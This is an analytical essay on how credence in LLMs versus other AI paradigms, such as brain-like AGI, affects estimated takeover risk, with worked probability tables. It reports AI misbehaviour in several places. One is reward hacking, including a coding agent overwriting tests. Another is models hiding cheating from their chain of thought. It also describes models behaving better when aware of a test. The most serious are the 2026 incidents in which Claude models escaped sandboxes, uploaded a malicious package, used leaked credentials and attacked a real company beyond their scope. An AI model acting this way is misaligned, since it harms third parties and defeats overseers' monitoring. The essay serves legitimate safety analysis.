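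Two contributors estimated that the future without a takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. At the upper figure, lowering the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as lowering it by 1.5 in the 2027 case. Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start at once should probably focus on early arrival, because they can achieve much more in that case. It concludes that funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because spending a large amount of money well takes time.

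These recommendations can't be used to estimate risk. If few people have time to prepare for an early arrival, each of them may be able to do more good, but we can't infer from this alone whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Forethought considers the level of risk separately and thinks it is probably lower on longer timelines.

### Counting a new paradigm's danger twice

The later transformative AI arrives, the less likely it is to be an LLM. If it arrives in 2028 it will very likely be one, but by 2060 it may well be something else. Forethought suggests that LLMs may be unusually safe because they learn about human values from human text, which is a reason to expect less risk from early arrival. Its overall judgement that later arrival is safer already takes this into account, so adding extra risk to that judgement for a non-LLM successor would count the same danger twice.

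The remedy is to give every combination of paradigm and date its own credence and its own conditional risk, and then add up the products:

total risk = Σ_i Σ_t p_it × r_it

Here p_it is the credence that paradigm i comes first and arrives in period t, and r_it is the risk in that case. The next table uses illustrative numbers for two paradigms and two periods, and leaves out "none" for simplicity.

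| | Arrives by 2040 | Arrives after 2040 | Either period |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 50% credence, 12% risk | 10% credence, 8% risk | 60% credence, 11.3% risk |
| Other paradigms | 10% credence, 30% risk | 30% credence, 20% risk | 40% credence, 22.5% risk |
| **Either paradigm** | **60% credence, 15% risk** | **40% credence, 17% risk** | **100% credence, 15.8% risk** |

Later arrival makes each paradigm a third less dangerous, but late arrivals are riskier overall, at 17% compared with 15% for early ones. This is because the other paradigms, which are riskier, make up three quarters of late arrivals and only a sixth of early ones.

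Suppose someone moves 20 points of probability from early LLMs, where the risk is 12%, to late arrivals of another paradigm, where it is 20%. Total risk rises by 20% × (20% − 12%), or 1.6 points. Someone who had only the 17% figure for late arrivals might multiply it by 2.5, because the other paradigms are two and a half times as dangerous as LLMs. That gives 42.5%, more than double the correct 20%, and an apparent rise in total risk of 6.1 points. Someone else might start from the 22.5% for other paradigms and take off a third for late arrival. That gives 15%, which is too low because most of the arrivals behind the 22.5% were already late.

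Lifland didn't divide his forecast by paradigm, so his figures can be read in two ways. One is that they describe LLMs at every date, in which case LLMs would carry a 45% risk after 2060. If a new paradigm arriving then were equally dangerous, moving 8 percentage points of probability to it from LLMs before 2030 would lower total risk by 1.2 points. If the new paradigm's risk were one third higher, at 60%, it would cancel the benefit of more than thirty years of delay. If it arrived between 2040 and 2060, a risk one fifth higher than that of LLMs at the same date would be enough to cancel the benefit.

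Suppose instead that the 45% is an average over all arrivals after 2060, and that new paradigms make up four fifths of them. The average risk from new paradigms is then at most 56% (45% / 0.8), even if LLMs arriving that late carried no risk. If early LLMs carry the 60% risk that Lifland gave for 2025 to 2030, moving the 8 points of probability from them to new paradigms after 2060 would still lower total risk by at least 0.3 points.

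## Whether the alternatives are more dangerous than language models

The worked examples assume a conditional risk of 25% for reinforcement-learning agents and 10% for LLMs. Nobody has measured either figure, but the break-even share for "none" depends on the ratio between them. With these figures, it is 60%. If the two were equally dangerous, it would be zero, and any credence that went to "none" would lower total risk.

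Byrnes has made perhaps the most detailed case for a high ratio. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that brain-like AGI would be much harder to align than LLMs, and in the companion essay that it would become superintelligent with very little warning.

### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

Byrnes first compares how LLMs and brain-like AGI would get their abilities. During pretraining, seeing a word in human text makes an LLM more likely to produce that word in the same context, so the model imitates people directly. People don't learn this way. Someone who sees a skateboarder may take up skateboarding if they admire the person, or avoid it if they despise them. Byrnes thinks these desires ultimately come from the brain's reward signals, and that a brain-like AGI would have reward signals but no automatic imitation. When an LLM takes a clever step, he says, the explanation is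 99% that a human would have done the same in a similar situation, whereas for a brain-like AGI it is 99% that the step is part of a plan the AI wants to carry out because of its past and present rewards.

He supports the figure for LLMs with a partly made-up example. An untrained model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of some hard theorem. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement, or 95%. The other 5% could still matter for safety, because a human might do many different things and the later training affects which of them the model does.

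The difference in learning leads to different motives. Byrnes imagines someone without social instincts who sees a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but feels no wish to fit in or to be fair to the others in the queue. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to see people this way by default, as one more mechanism to understand and exploit. It might cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperation benefits it and still betray people in the other 5%. When a human is kind, we can usually infer that they aren't plotting something, since nearly all humans have social instincts. Byrnes thinks the same inference is reasonable for an LLM that mostly imitates humans, but not for an agent that learned to be kind because kindness was rewarded.

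Critics expect developers to combine any new method with LLMs, which would carry over some of the human habits. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Foom & Doom 2*, says that if agents like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, take over, they will probably use LLMs as a component. He adds that training on human feedback, methods for inspecting a network, and controls on untrusted AI should transfer too. Byrnes replies that automatic imitation would interfere with learning, just as a student who repeated whatever the teacher said, instead of asking what it meant, would learn less. He therefore expects a hybrid to do no better than an LLM.

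Events since then have weakened that reply. Today's LLMs already combine imitation with a lot of reinforcement learning, and they have surpassed the people they imitated in at least some fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Byrnes sets a harder test for AGI, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. Such hybrids might still fail that test, but it is no longer safe to assume that the paradigm after LLMs will contain no imitation.

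### Writing down what an AI should want

Without imitation, a brain-like AGI would get its desires from its reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens. Programmers have to write this function in code, and reinforcement learning often finds ways to score well that they never intended. One program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could not lose. A coding agent that earns points for passing tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. These worries became less common after ChatGPT, because an LLM asked to help make paperclips gives the ordinary help a person would, but Byrnes expects them to return.

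Even a good reward function might not be enough to make an agent safe. An agent that plans ahead judges each plan by its own learned estimate of future reward, and the true reward can correct a bad estimate only after the agent has acted. That is too late if the plan was to copy itself onto other computers or to rewrite its reward function.

LLM developers train a second network on examples of good and bad answers and use its score as the reward, which seems to avoid the need to write rules. Byrnes doubts that this would work for brain-like AGI. With LLMs, the score only nudges the model towards some habits it already has, and developers can add a penalty that keeps it close to its pretrained state. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour from the reward. That takes much stronger optimisation, which finds the cases that the scoring network gets wrong. Raters also can't penalise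 bad behaviour they don't notice, so an agent can get the same reward by hiding it as by avoiding it.

Byrnes considers an objection to his own view, which is that when developers push an LLM too hard towards a high score, it produces gibberish, such as the word "bean" over and over, rather than becoming a dangerous schemer. He answers that this happens because current reinforcement learning is weak outside settings like chess, and that an algorithm good enough to plan a moon landing would pursue a badly chosen goal competently. His answer seems right if such an algorithm exists, but we can't learn much about how it would behave from experiments on today's weaker algorithms.

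Byrnes is more hopeful than this argument may suggest. He thinks the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. He also thinks programmers would have an easier job than the familiar analogy with evolution implies, because they can directly write the drives that shape behaviour, which evolution had to design by trial and error. His high estimate of risk is therefore partly a forecast that nobody will find the right code in time, and it would fall a long way if somebody did.

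Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope draw a more optimistic lesson from the brain, and say that their optimism does not depend on LLMs. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they point out that the brain's reward system is simple and crude, yet it reliably produces people who feel empathy and love their children. Developers can adjust every connection in an artificial network, so they should be able to do better. Pope had put the chance of doom at around 5% earlier that year in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to one of the best-known pessimists.

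But being able to change every connection in an AI doesn't tell programmers which changes would make it honest. The evidence from human brains is also mixed, because some people grow up without normal social instincts, and teaching them about empathy can simply make them better at faking it. Byrnes and the two optimists agree that a reward system can produce kindness, but disagree about how likely programmers are to find one that does.

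*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests whether methods for interpreting and steering transformers also work on recurrent networks, including Mamba and RWKV. A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at the whole text. Most of the methods still worked, and the compressed state made some of them work better, so some recurrent networks may be easier to interpret and steer than transformers. This is a good reason not to treat every departure from the transformer as a danger. But these networks also learned from human text, so the result is little evidence about agents that learn mainly from reward.

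### From unimpressive to superintelligent

*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that once brain-like AGI first does things that clearly matter for AGI, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research, compared with the millions that *AI 2027* imagines for LLMs. In calendar time, Byrnes expects the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take at most two years. At the low end, a single training run might pass both points within a week.

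His reasoning again depends on imitation, which he thinks limits how capable a system can become. A brain-like AGI would be more like AlphaZero, which started from nothing and had to reach the level of a skilled human, but then needed little extra work to go far past it. Anything that could stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would probably have already stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do that work, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make many copies.

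One objection is that weaker versions would come first. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were useful separately, and engineers should be able to add them one at a time. Byrnes accepts that early versions would be worse, but thinks few people would notice them because they would do nothing that LLMs couldn't already do. A reader who agreed with him compared this to copying a steam engine piece by piece, which may not work until the last piece is in place. The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that it is likely. LLMs are a partial counterexample, since their core idea is simple but took years of research to become useful.

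Takeoff would also be slower if, as some critics expect, the first version is inefficient. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Using DeepMind's published results on the game of Go, one critic estimated that going from a skilled human's level to well beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If that is a rough guide, a laboratory already using most of its computers could not quickly get the computing power it needed.

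Byrnes thinks researchers would make the algorithm efficient while it still seemed irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of work could shorten it. He expects a full run to take a couple of weeks. The algorithm's details could come from about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works. He challenges his critics to name something that would let an AI do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence for hundreds of person-years. Computing efficiency seems a reasonable answer. A critic who accepts that answer expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, possibly a decade, even if advanced AI comes from something other than LLMs.

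The speed matters because it affects what people could do about misaligned AI. If one gaming graphics card is enough, Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train a superintelligence, and inspecting large data centres would do little good. Tests for dangerous skills would be unreliable too, because an AI that never stops learning can acquire those skills after it is tested. Using a weaker AI to check a sample of its decisions would also be difficult. If the stronger AI had spent six months planning a company, the weaker one would need to learn most of what the stronger one had learned to judge any one decision. A careful leader could choose to go slowly, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best, and only if the leader kept the algorithm secret.

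Most of this would change if the first version needed a large data centre. Only a few organisations could then build it, and governments would know where to look. Suppose, for illustration, that the 25% risk for reinforcement-learning agents is an average of 35% if they are cheap to train and 15% if they are expensive, with each equally likely. Someone who is sure they will be expensive should use 15%, which lowers the break-even share for "none" from 60% to 33%. In that case, the agents would be much less dangerous than Byrnes expects, even if his alignment argument is entirely correct.

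### Why LLMs may be safer

People can tell an LLM what they want in ordinary language, and it has learned from human text what they usually mean. That removes much of the difficulty of writing a reward function. Its concepts of harm, permission and honesty also come from people, which gives researchers some idea of what to look for inside the network. This reassurance is limited because human text also includes lies, threats and a great deal of fiction. Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, made death threats against users.

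LLMs also do much of their reasoning in a chain of thought, written in words that people or other AI systems can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, describes this as a rare opportunity for safety but warns that it may be fragile. Reinforcement-learning agents like MuZero plan with numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, so they would lack readable reasoning unless somebody added it.

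Readable reasoning is already less useful than it sounds. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their chain of thought and didn't reliably admit it when asked. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

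### Reinforcement learning inside LLMs

The conditional risk of LLMs can therefore change. Byrnes expects it to rise as developers use more reinforcement learning, and explains why with a set of pie charts. As an illustration, suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behaviour is sincere kindness, 5% is treacherous kindness, which would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and 35% is incoherent or bad-tempered. Training on human feedback removes the last part but can't separate the other two, because they look the same to raters. The ratio of sincere to treacherous kindness stays at 12 to 1, so the treacherous share rises to 7.7%. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which Byrnes expects to lower that ratio. If it fell to 6 to 1, the treacherous share would be 14%.

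Recent incidents fit part of this account. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. When Anthropic reran the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

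Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to hide anything. This looks more like the result of rewarding success at any cost than like the patient scheming that worries Byrnes most. Still, the model's mistaken reasoning would have fooled one of Anthropic's own monitors, which accepted that the environment was a simulation.

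Another of the four cases showed the advantage of language. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It knew the company was real but assumed, without asking, that it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added written clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The UK institute saw similar behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

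Later models have behaved more safely in tests. In a simulation based on these incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a larger test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to keep a model isolated). Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

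Byrnes asked whether developers could improve a model's competence without making it less trustworthy. These results suggest that they can at least reduce the loss of trustworthiness. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and that adding exercises aimed at alignment made it less common. So the amount of reinforcement learning is a poor guide to danger by itself, because what developers reward also matters.

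But the models may be behaving well partly because they recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a reviewer judged that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% might not carry over to real use.

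After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In November it kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, though he notes that the new model is better at acting covertly. These ratings cover existing models, whereas the conditional risk of LLMs in the partition concerns a future model capable of changing the world. A "low" rating today is therefore compatible with a conditional risk of 10% or much higher.

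Byrnes thinks it would be much higher. If LLMs can become AGI at all, he expects developers to get them there with far more reinforcement learning and with learning that never stops, which would remove what makes them safe. He also expects such LLMs to then invent the more dangerous paradigm. A reader of his essay replied that this path still has an advantage, because developers could add the dangerous ingredients gradually and practise on the systems in between. The last step would still be frightening, because all the ingredients would be together for the first time.

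If Byrnes is right about this, the two paradigms are closer in risk. With LLMs at 20% and reinforcement-learning agents at 25%, the break-even share for "none" is only 20%. Someone convinced by his whole argument should worry about both paradigms, and expect doubt about LLMs to raise total risk less than his warnings about the next paradigm might suggest.

### Designs meant to be safer

Some researchers want to replace LLMs because they think another design would be safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories to explain its observations, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities where the theories disagree. The system could also protect people from other AI systems by estimating the chance that an action they propose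 would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

The main objection is that a good enough predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A simple program could do the same without the user, and companies that want work done would have good reason to write one. The design might then be safe only as long as everybody used it as intended. This objection applies less to using the predictor as a guard, which would also make LLMs safer.

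LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine that has goals. It plans by searching for the actions that its world model predicts will minimize a cost function. Designers fix part of this function in advance, and training can't alter that part. LeCun has since called such systems objective-driven, and argues that they would be easier to control than LLMs because designers could build firm safety limits into the objectives, and LLMs have no comparable place for them.

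The design usefully gives safety rules a place in the program, but someone still has to work out what the rules should be. LeCun suggests, for example, that a machine might acquire empathy if perceiving joy in nearby humans lowered the cost it is designed to minimize. But a powerful planner could produce joyful faces in ways nobody would want. It would also avoid only the harms that its model of the world predicts.

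A third proposal is to require proof that an AI is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an AI's output would lead only to those outcomes. Proofs are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. The main obstacle is the model of the world, because a proof about the model protects people only as far as the model is accurate. An accurate model may be achievable for a piece of software, but it is much harder to build for an AI that talks to millions of people, because nobody can describe their reactions precisely.

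These designs affect total risk only in proportion to their chance of coming first, which is lower if safety makes them slower to build or less useful. Suppose a fifth of the credence that moves from LLMs to other paradigms goes to a design with a risk of 5%, and the rest goes to agents with a risk of 25%. The average risk is then 21%, and the break-even share for "none" falls only from 60% to 52%.

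### What evidence about LLMs says about the alternatives

The break-even share depends on the ratio of the two risks, so news about LLMs leaves it unchanged if the risk of the alternatives changes by the same factor. Suppose the incidents of 2026 persuade someone to raise the conditional risk of LLMs from 10% to 14%. If they blame reinforcement learning, they should probably raise the figure for reinforcement-learning agents too. Raising that figure from 25% to 35% would keep the break-even share at 60%, although both paradigms would look worse. If they blame something peculiar to LLMs, such as a habit learned from fiction, the risk for the agents stays at 25% and the break-even share falls to 44%. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

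Whether we should expect other kinds of AI to behave as well as Claude depends on why Claude behaves well. If Claude is pleasant mostly because it imitates people, that gives us no reason to expect a brain-like AGI to be pleasant. If training on human feedback made it pleasant, more of that behaviour might transfer. Experiments that varied the amounts of imitation and reward separately would help more with this comparison than another safety score for a finished LLM.

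The most direct evidence about brain-like AGI comes from human brains, which show that a learning system of roughly this kind can be kind or callous depending on its innate drives. That supports a wide range of estimates of the risk if such AGI is built, more than any particular number. Toy agents that exploit their reward functions are also evidence, but their algorithms are far weaker than the one that worries Byrnes. Comparing incident counts would be misleading, because Anthropic has searched about 481 million language-model transcripts for cases like those of 2026, while brain-like AGI doesn't exist yet and so can't have caused any.

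## What follows from the alternatives being less studied

Researchers can test LLMs directly, while most beliefs about the dangers of brain-like AGI rest on theory and analogy. Knowing less about the risk from brain-like AGI does not imply that the risk is higher, and a shift in probability from LLMs to brain-like AGI raises total risk only if brain-like AGI is more dangerous.

Suppose one person has a 20% credence in reinforcement-learning agents and is sure that their conditional risk is 25%. The agents then contribute 5 percentage points to total risk. A second person has the same credence but thinks the conditional risk is equally likely to be 5% or 45%. The contribution is 0.20 × (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45%), which is also 5 points. Any spread that averages 25% gives the same answer, however wide.

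The second person has more to learn. Using the other numbers from the worked example, both people estimate total risk at 11.75%. An experiment that settled the agents' conditional risk would move the second person's estimate to either 7.75% or 15.75%. That makes the experiment well worth running, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate beforehand.

Ignorance raises the estimate only if it raises the average. This can happen when a risk seems small, because the risk can't be lower than zero but could be much higher than the best guess. Someone whose best guess is 5%, but who thinks 0.5% and 50% are just as likely, has an average of 18.5%. Near the top of the scale, the effect reverses. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes finds it baffling that anyone puts the chance of doom at 50% or less. Someone whose best guess is 90%, but who thinks 50% and 99% are just as likely, has an average of about 80%,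 so admitting ignorance should make a committed pessimist less worried.

Neglect can also shift the average by leaving people with fewer defences when the AI arrives. The size of the shift depends on how unevenly researchers divide their effort and how much of the work on LLMs would still be useful.

### How safety research is divided

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of public work into about 70 research agendas and estimates the full-time staff of many of them. The table shows three of the largest and five that don't assume LLMs.

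| Agenda | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (correcting a model's behaviour by further training) | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering (working out what a network computes) | 100–200 |
| Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model in use) | More than 100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 20–70 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Safety of brain-like AGI | 1–5 |
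| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 |

Adding four small theoretical agendas to the last five rows gives roughly 40 to 230 people, less than half the number on iterative alignment alone. The count is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and gave no figure for agent foundations, the general theory of what agents and goals are. The review's *Methodology* page warns that people can appear under several agendas, and Byrnes appears under both reinforcement learning and brain-like AGI. Some of the reinforcement-learning papers are also about LLMs.

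Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them would agree, if asked, that AI methods might change a lot on the way, but that they answer every other question as if the methods will stay the same.

Earlier interviews found more disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven said the first human-level AI would be roughly an LLM with improvements, and four said it would be quite different. One of the four, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected human-level AI to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with LLMs. The sample was small and the question was about human-level AI,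 so we can't tell from these interviews how much opinion has changed since.

Two of the seven thought the field should concentrate on LLMs however likely they are to succeed, because nobody can study a paradigm that doesn't exist yet. They compared this to watching for an oncoming truck even though heart disease kills more people. The argument is reasonable for the catch-all but weaker for brain-like AGI, since researchers can study brains and reward functions now, and between one and five people are doing so.

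### What could carry over directly

Some research on LLMs would apply to a different kind of AI with little change. Most of the examples assume that the new AI is at least as capable as today's LLMs but not vastly superhuman, and that people can train it to do particular things.

Tests that look only at behaviour should be the easiest to reuse. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 34 papers on testing capabilities and 13 on testing autonomy. A test of whether a system can break into a network doesn't depend on how the system works inside. A test of character can be reused only if a score predicts the same behaviour in both kinds of AI. Questions that reliably identify LLMs that flatter users might predict nothing about an agent that never learned from human text.

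Many methods for looking inside a network rely on a different assumption, that an AI uses only a small part of its knowledge for each task. They break the network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at once, and work out what each one represents. These methods could work on any AI that fits the assumption. If different AIs also learn similar concepts from the same world, researchers might be able to translate a new system's internal states into an LLM's, and from there into English. Researchers have already had some success with small reinforcement-learning agents. One paper in Arb Research's list reports finding a model of the rules of Sokoban, a puzzle game, inside a network that plays it. But one of the small theoretical agendas starts from the expectation that these tools will fail if later AI runs on something very unlike today's chips and matrix arithmetic.

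Researchers also deliberately train LLMs to misbehave. They may give a model a hidden goal and ask another team to find it, or give it tasks where it can cheat and see whether it starts misbehaving in other ways. They could rerun these experiments on a new system, perhaps with LLMs writing the code, but the results would be informative only if the planted fault resembled one that might arise naturally in that system. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) discusses an Anthropic result in which steps to reduce cheating also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI employee took it as strong evidence that alignment is solvable, but the essay's conclusion is less optimistic. If cheating and malice go together in LLMs because human writing connects them, the result may not hold for an agent that learned from reward alone.

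Training a model to confess its misdeeds could carry over to any system that can report on itself in language, but reading a chain of thought only works if the system reasons in words. Security measures depend least on the paradigm, because they only require that the system runs on computers people control and isn't clever enough to get around them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats monitoring and access control as a second line of defence that can limit harm even if the model is misaligned.

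How much carries over also depends on how different the successor is. *my research agenda and work* describes a project to predict how alignment might fail in LLMs with added human-like abilities. Nearly everything above would apply to a system like that.

Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff, which would leave at most two years to rerun experiments. He therefore wants alignment methods and testing procedures ready while the new paradigm still looks unimportant. Two years would be enough to repeat many LLM experiments, but if a single training run led straight to superintelligence, only methods that worked the first time would help.

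### Language models as assistants and guards

LLMs could help even if none of the research on them applied to their successor. People could use them to run safety experiments on the new system, search its records for signs of deception and block suspicious actions. The LLMs would have to be trustworthy, which includes trying hard at work that nobody can easily check and admitting when it fails, as well as not plotting. Research that makes LLMs honest about their results would therefore reduce the risk from other paradigms too.

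Byrnes doubts that AI can do much of the alignment work. He argues that an unaligned AI will at best try to impress people, who have often been impressed by bad ideas about alignment. He also doesn't expect much from early versions of the new paradigm, because by the time they could contribute to alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be far easier for them. His expectations of LLMs as research tools now look too low for coding and running experiments, but may still be right for conceptual work.

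The same LLMs might also speed up the search for the successor, so the net effect on risk depends on whether they speed up safety work more, which nobody has measured.

### The case that language models tell us almost nothing

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that people use "AI" for two different things. The traditional worry is about systems that model the world and plan as humans do, but with more power and different values. Humans are the only known example of this kind of planner, and they scheme, deceive and fight over small differences in values. The reassuring evidence comes from LLMs, which in his view don't plan this way. He accepted that evidence, but took it to show that LLMs were not on course to become AGI, rather than that AGI would be safe.

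On this view, the same limitation that makes LLMs less capable also makes them safe, so removing it would make them unsafe. Ruthenis imagined a researcher who correctly concludes that current models are harmless, then finds a small change to the architecture that makes them much more capable. The researcher still thinks of the result as an LLM and doesn't notice that the old conclusion no longer applies. Research on LLMs would then have made the next paradigm more dangerous by creating false confidence.

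One reader replied that AI need not be smarter than people to change the world, because well-aligned AIs of human ability running a hundred times faster could do more alignment research in a year than people have ever done. The reader also saw about a 15% chance that LLMs would automate research while still able to plan only in visible words, and another reader thought the chance was much higher. The first reader agreed that a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence about more powerful systems, but thought we could learn a good deal from careful experiments on LLMs. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been accurate, but stood by the main point that AGI need not share the limits of today's AIs.

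Ruthenis expected LLMs to remain harmless and make no great discoveries, but this year's break-ins and mathematical discoveries count against both expectations. They fit the argument's claim that ability and danger grow together, although the latest Claude models have behaved better in tests. They also weaken another part of the argument, because LLMs now look more like the systems Ruthenis worried about, which makes experiments on them better evidence about AGI than they were in 2023.

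Some LLM sceptics conclude that safety research on LLMs is worth little because LLMs are not the route to AGI. One compares it to aviation safety research on hydrogen and helium, which was useless once aeroplanes replaced airships. The comparison works for research on features peculiar to LLMs, such as the chain of thought, but much less well for behavioural tests or computer security.

Research on LLMs can be valuable even to someone who doubts that they will lead to advanced AI. *when capabilities work is the safe bet* compares how the chance of doom changes when someone's efforts make one outcome or another 10% more or less likely. After the proportional shift, a person has 40% on LLMs and 30% on reinforcement-learning agents. Cutting the agents' conditional risk by a tenth, from 25% to 22.5%, lowers total risk by 0.75 points, while cutting that of LLMs by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, lowers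 it by only 0.4. But if half of the LLM improvement carries over to the agents, their risk also falls by a twentieth, and the total reduction is about 0.78 points. With the same carry-over, research on LLMs would reduce total risk by half as much as research on the agents even for someone with *no* credence in LLMs. This assumes that the two cuts are equally hard to make. With so few people working on brain-like AGI, an extra researcher there may well achieve more.

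### How the share that carries over changes the total

The next example is also illustrative. Suppose the conditional risk of reinforcement-learning agents would be 30% if no LLM safety research carried over to them and 10%, the same as for LLMs, if all of it did. Between those points it falls in a straight line:

agents' conditional risk = 30% − 20% × (share that carries over)

A person with the original credences then moves twenty percentage points from LLMs, ten to the agents and ten to "none". The catch-all keeps its 5% credence and 15% risk.

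| Share that carries over | Agents' conditional risk | Total risk before the shift | Total risk after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 12.75% | 13.75% |
| A quarter | 25% | 11.75% | 12.25% |
| Half | 20% | 10.75% | 10.75% |
| Three quarters | 15% | 9.75% | 9.25% |
| All | 10% | 8.75% | 7.75% |

Doubt about LLMs raises total risk if less than half of the research carries over, and lowers it if more than half does. Someone who thinks every share is equally likely should use the average, one half, which puts the agents' risk at 20% and leaves the total unchanged. Ruthenis's story of false confidence amounts to a negative share, because the research would make the agents riskier. If it raised their risk to 35%, the shift in probability would add 1.5 points to the total.

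The example also assumes that missing research is the only reason the agents are more dangerous than LLMs. If learning from reward is riskier in itself, the agents' risk might fall only to 20% even if all the research on LLMs carried over. In that case, this person's doubt about LLMs could not lower the total risk, however much research carried over. The 25% used for the agents in earlier examples may already account for the shortage of research. If so, adding a penalty for neglect would count the shortage twice.

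## Two opposite conclusions from doubt about language models

Some people who doubt that LLMs will lead to advanced AI conclude that AI is nothing to worry about yet, while others conclude that the real danger is still to come. Both conclusions depend on the quantities in the total-risk sum, but the people who draw them rarely explain every step.

### The reassuring argument

This argument has two premises, and draws two conclusions from them.

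| Step | What it says about the sum | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs will not become transformative AI | Credence in LLMs is close to zero | An LLM or a close extension of one changes the world first |
| Nothing else will soon | Nearly all the lost credence goes to "none" | Another paradigm has a substantial hazard rate before the horizon |
| So the danger is remote | Total risk by the horizon is tiny | Either premise is uncertain, or the horizon is later |
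| So it needs little attention now | Nothing | Early preparation would do a lot to reduce a later danger |

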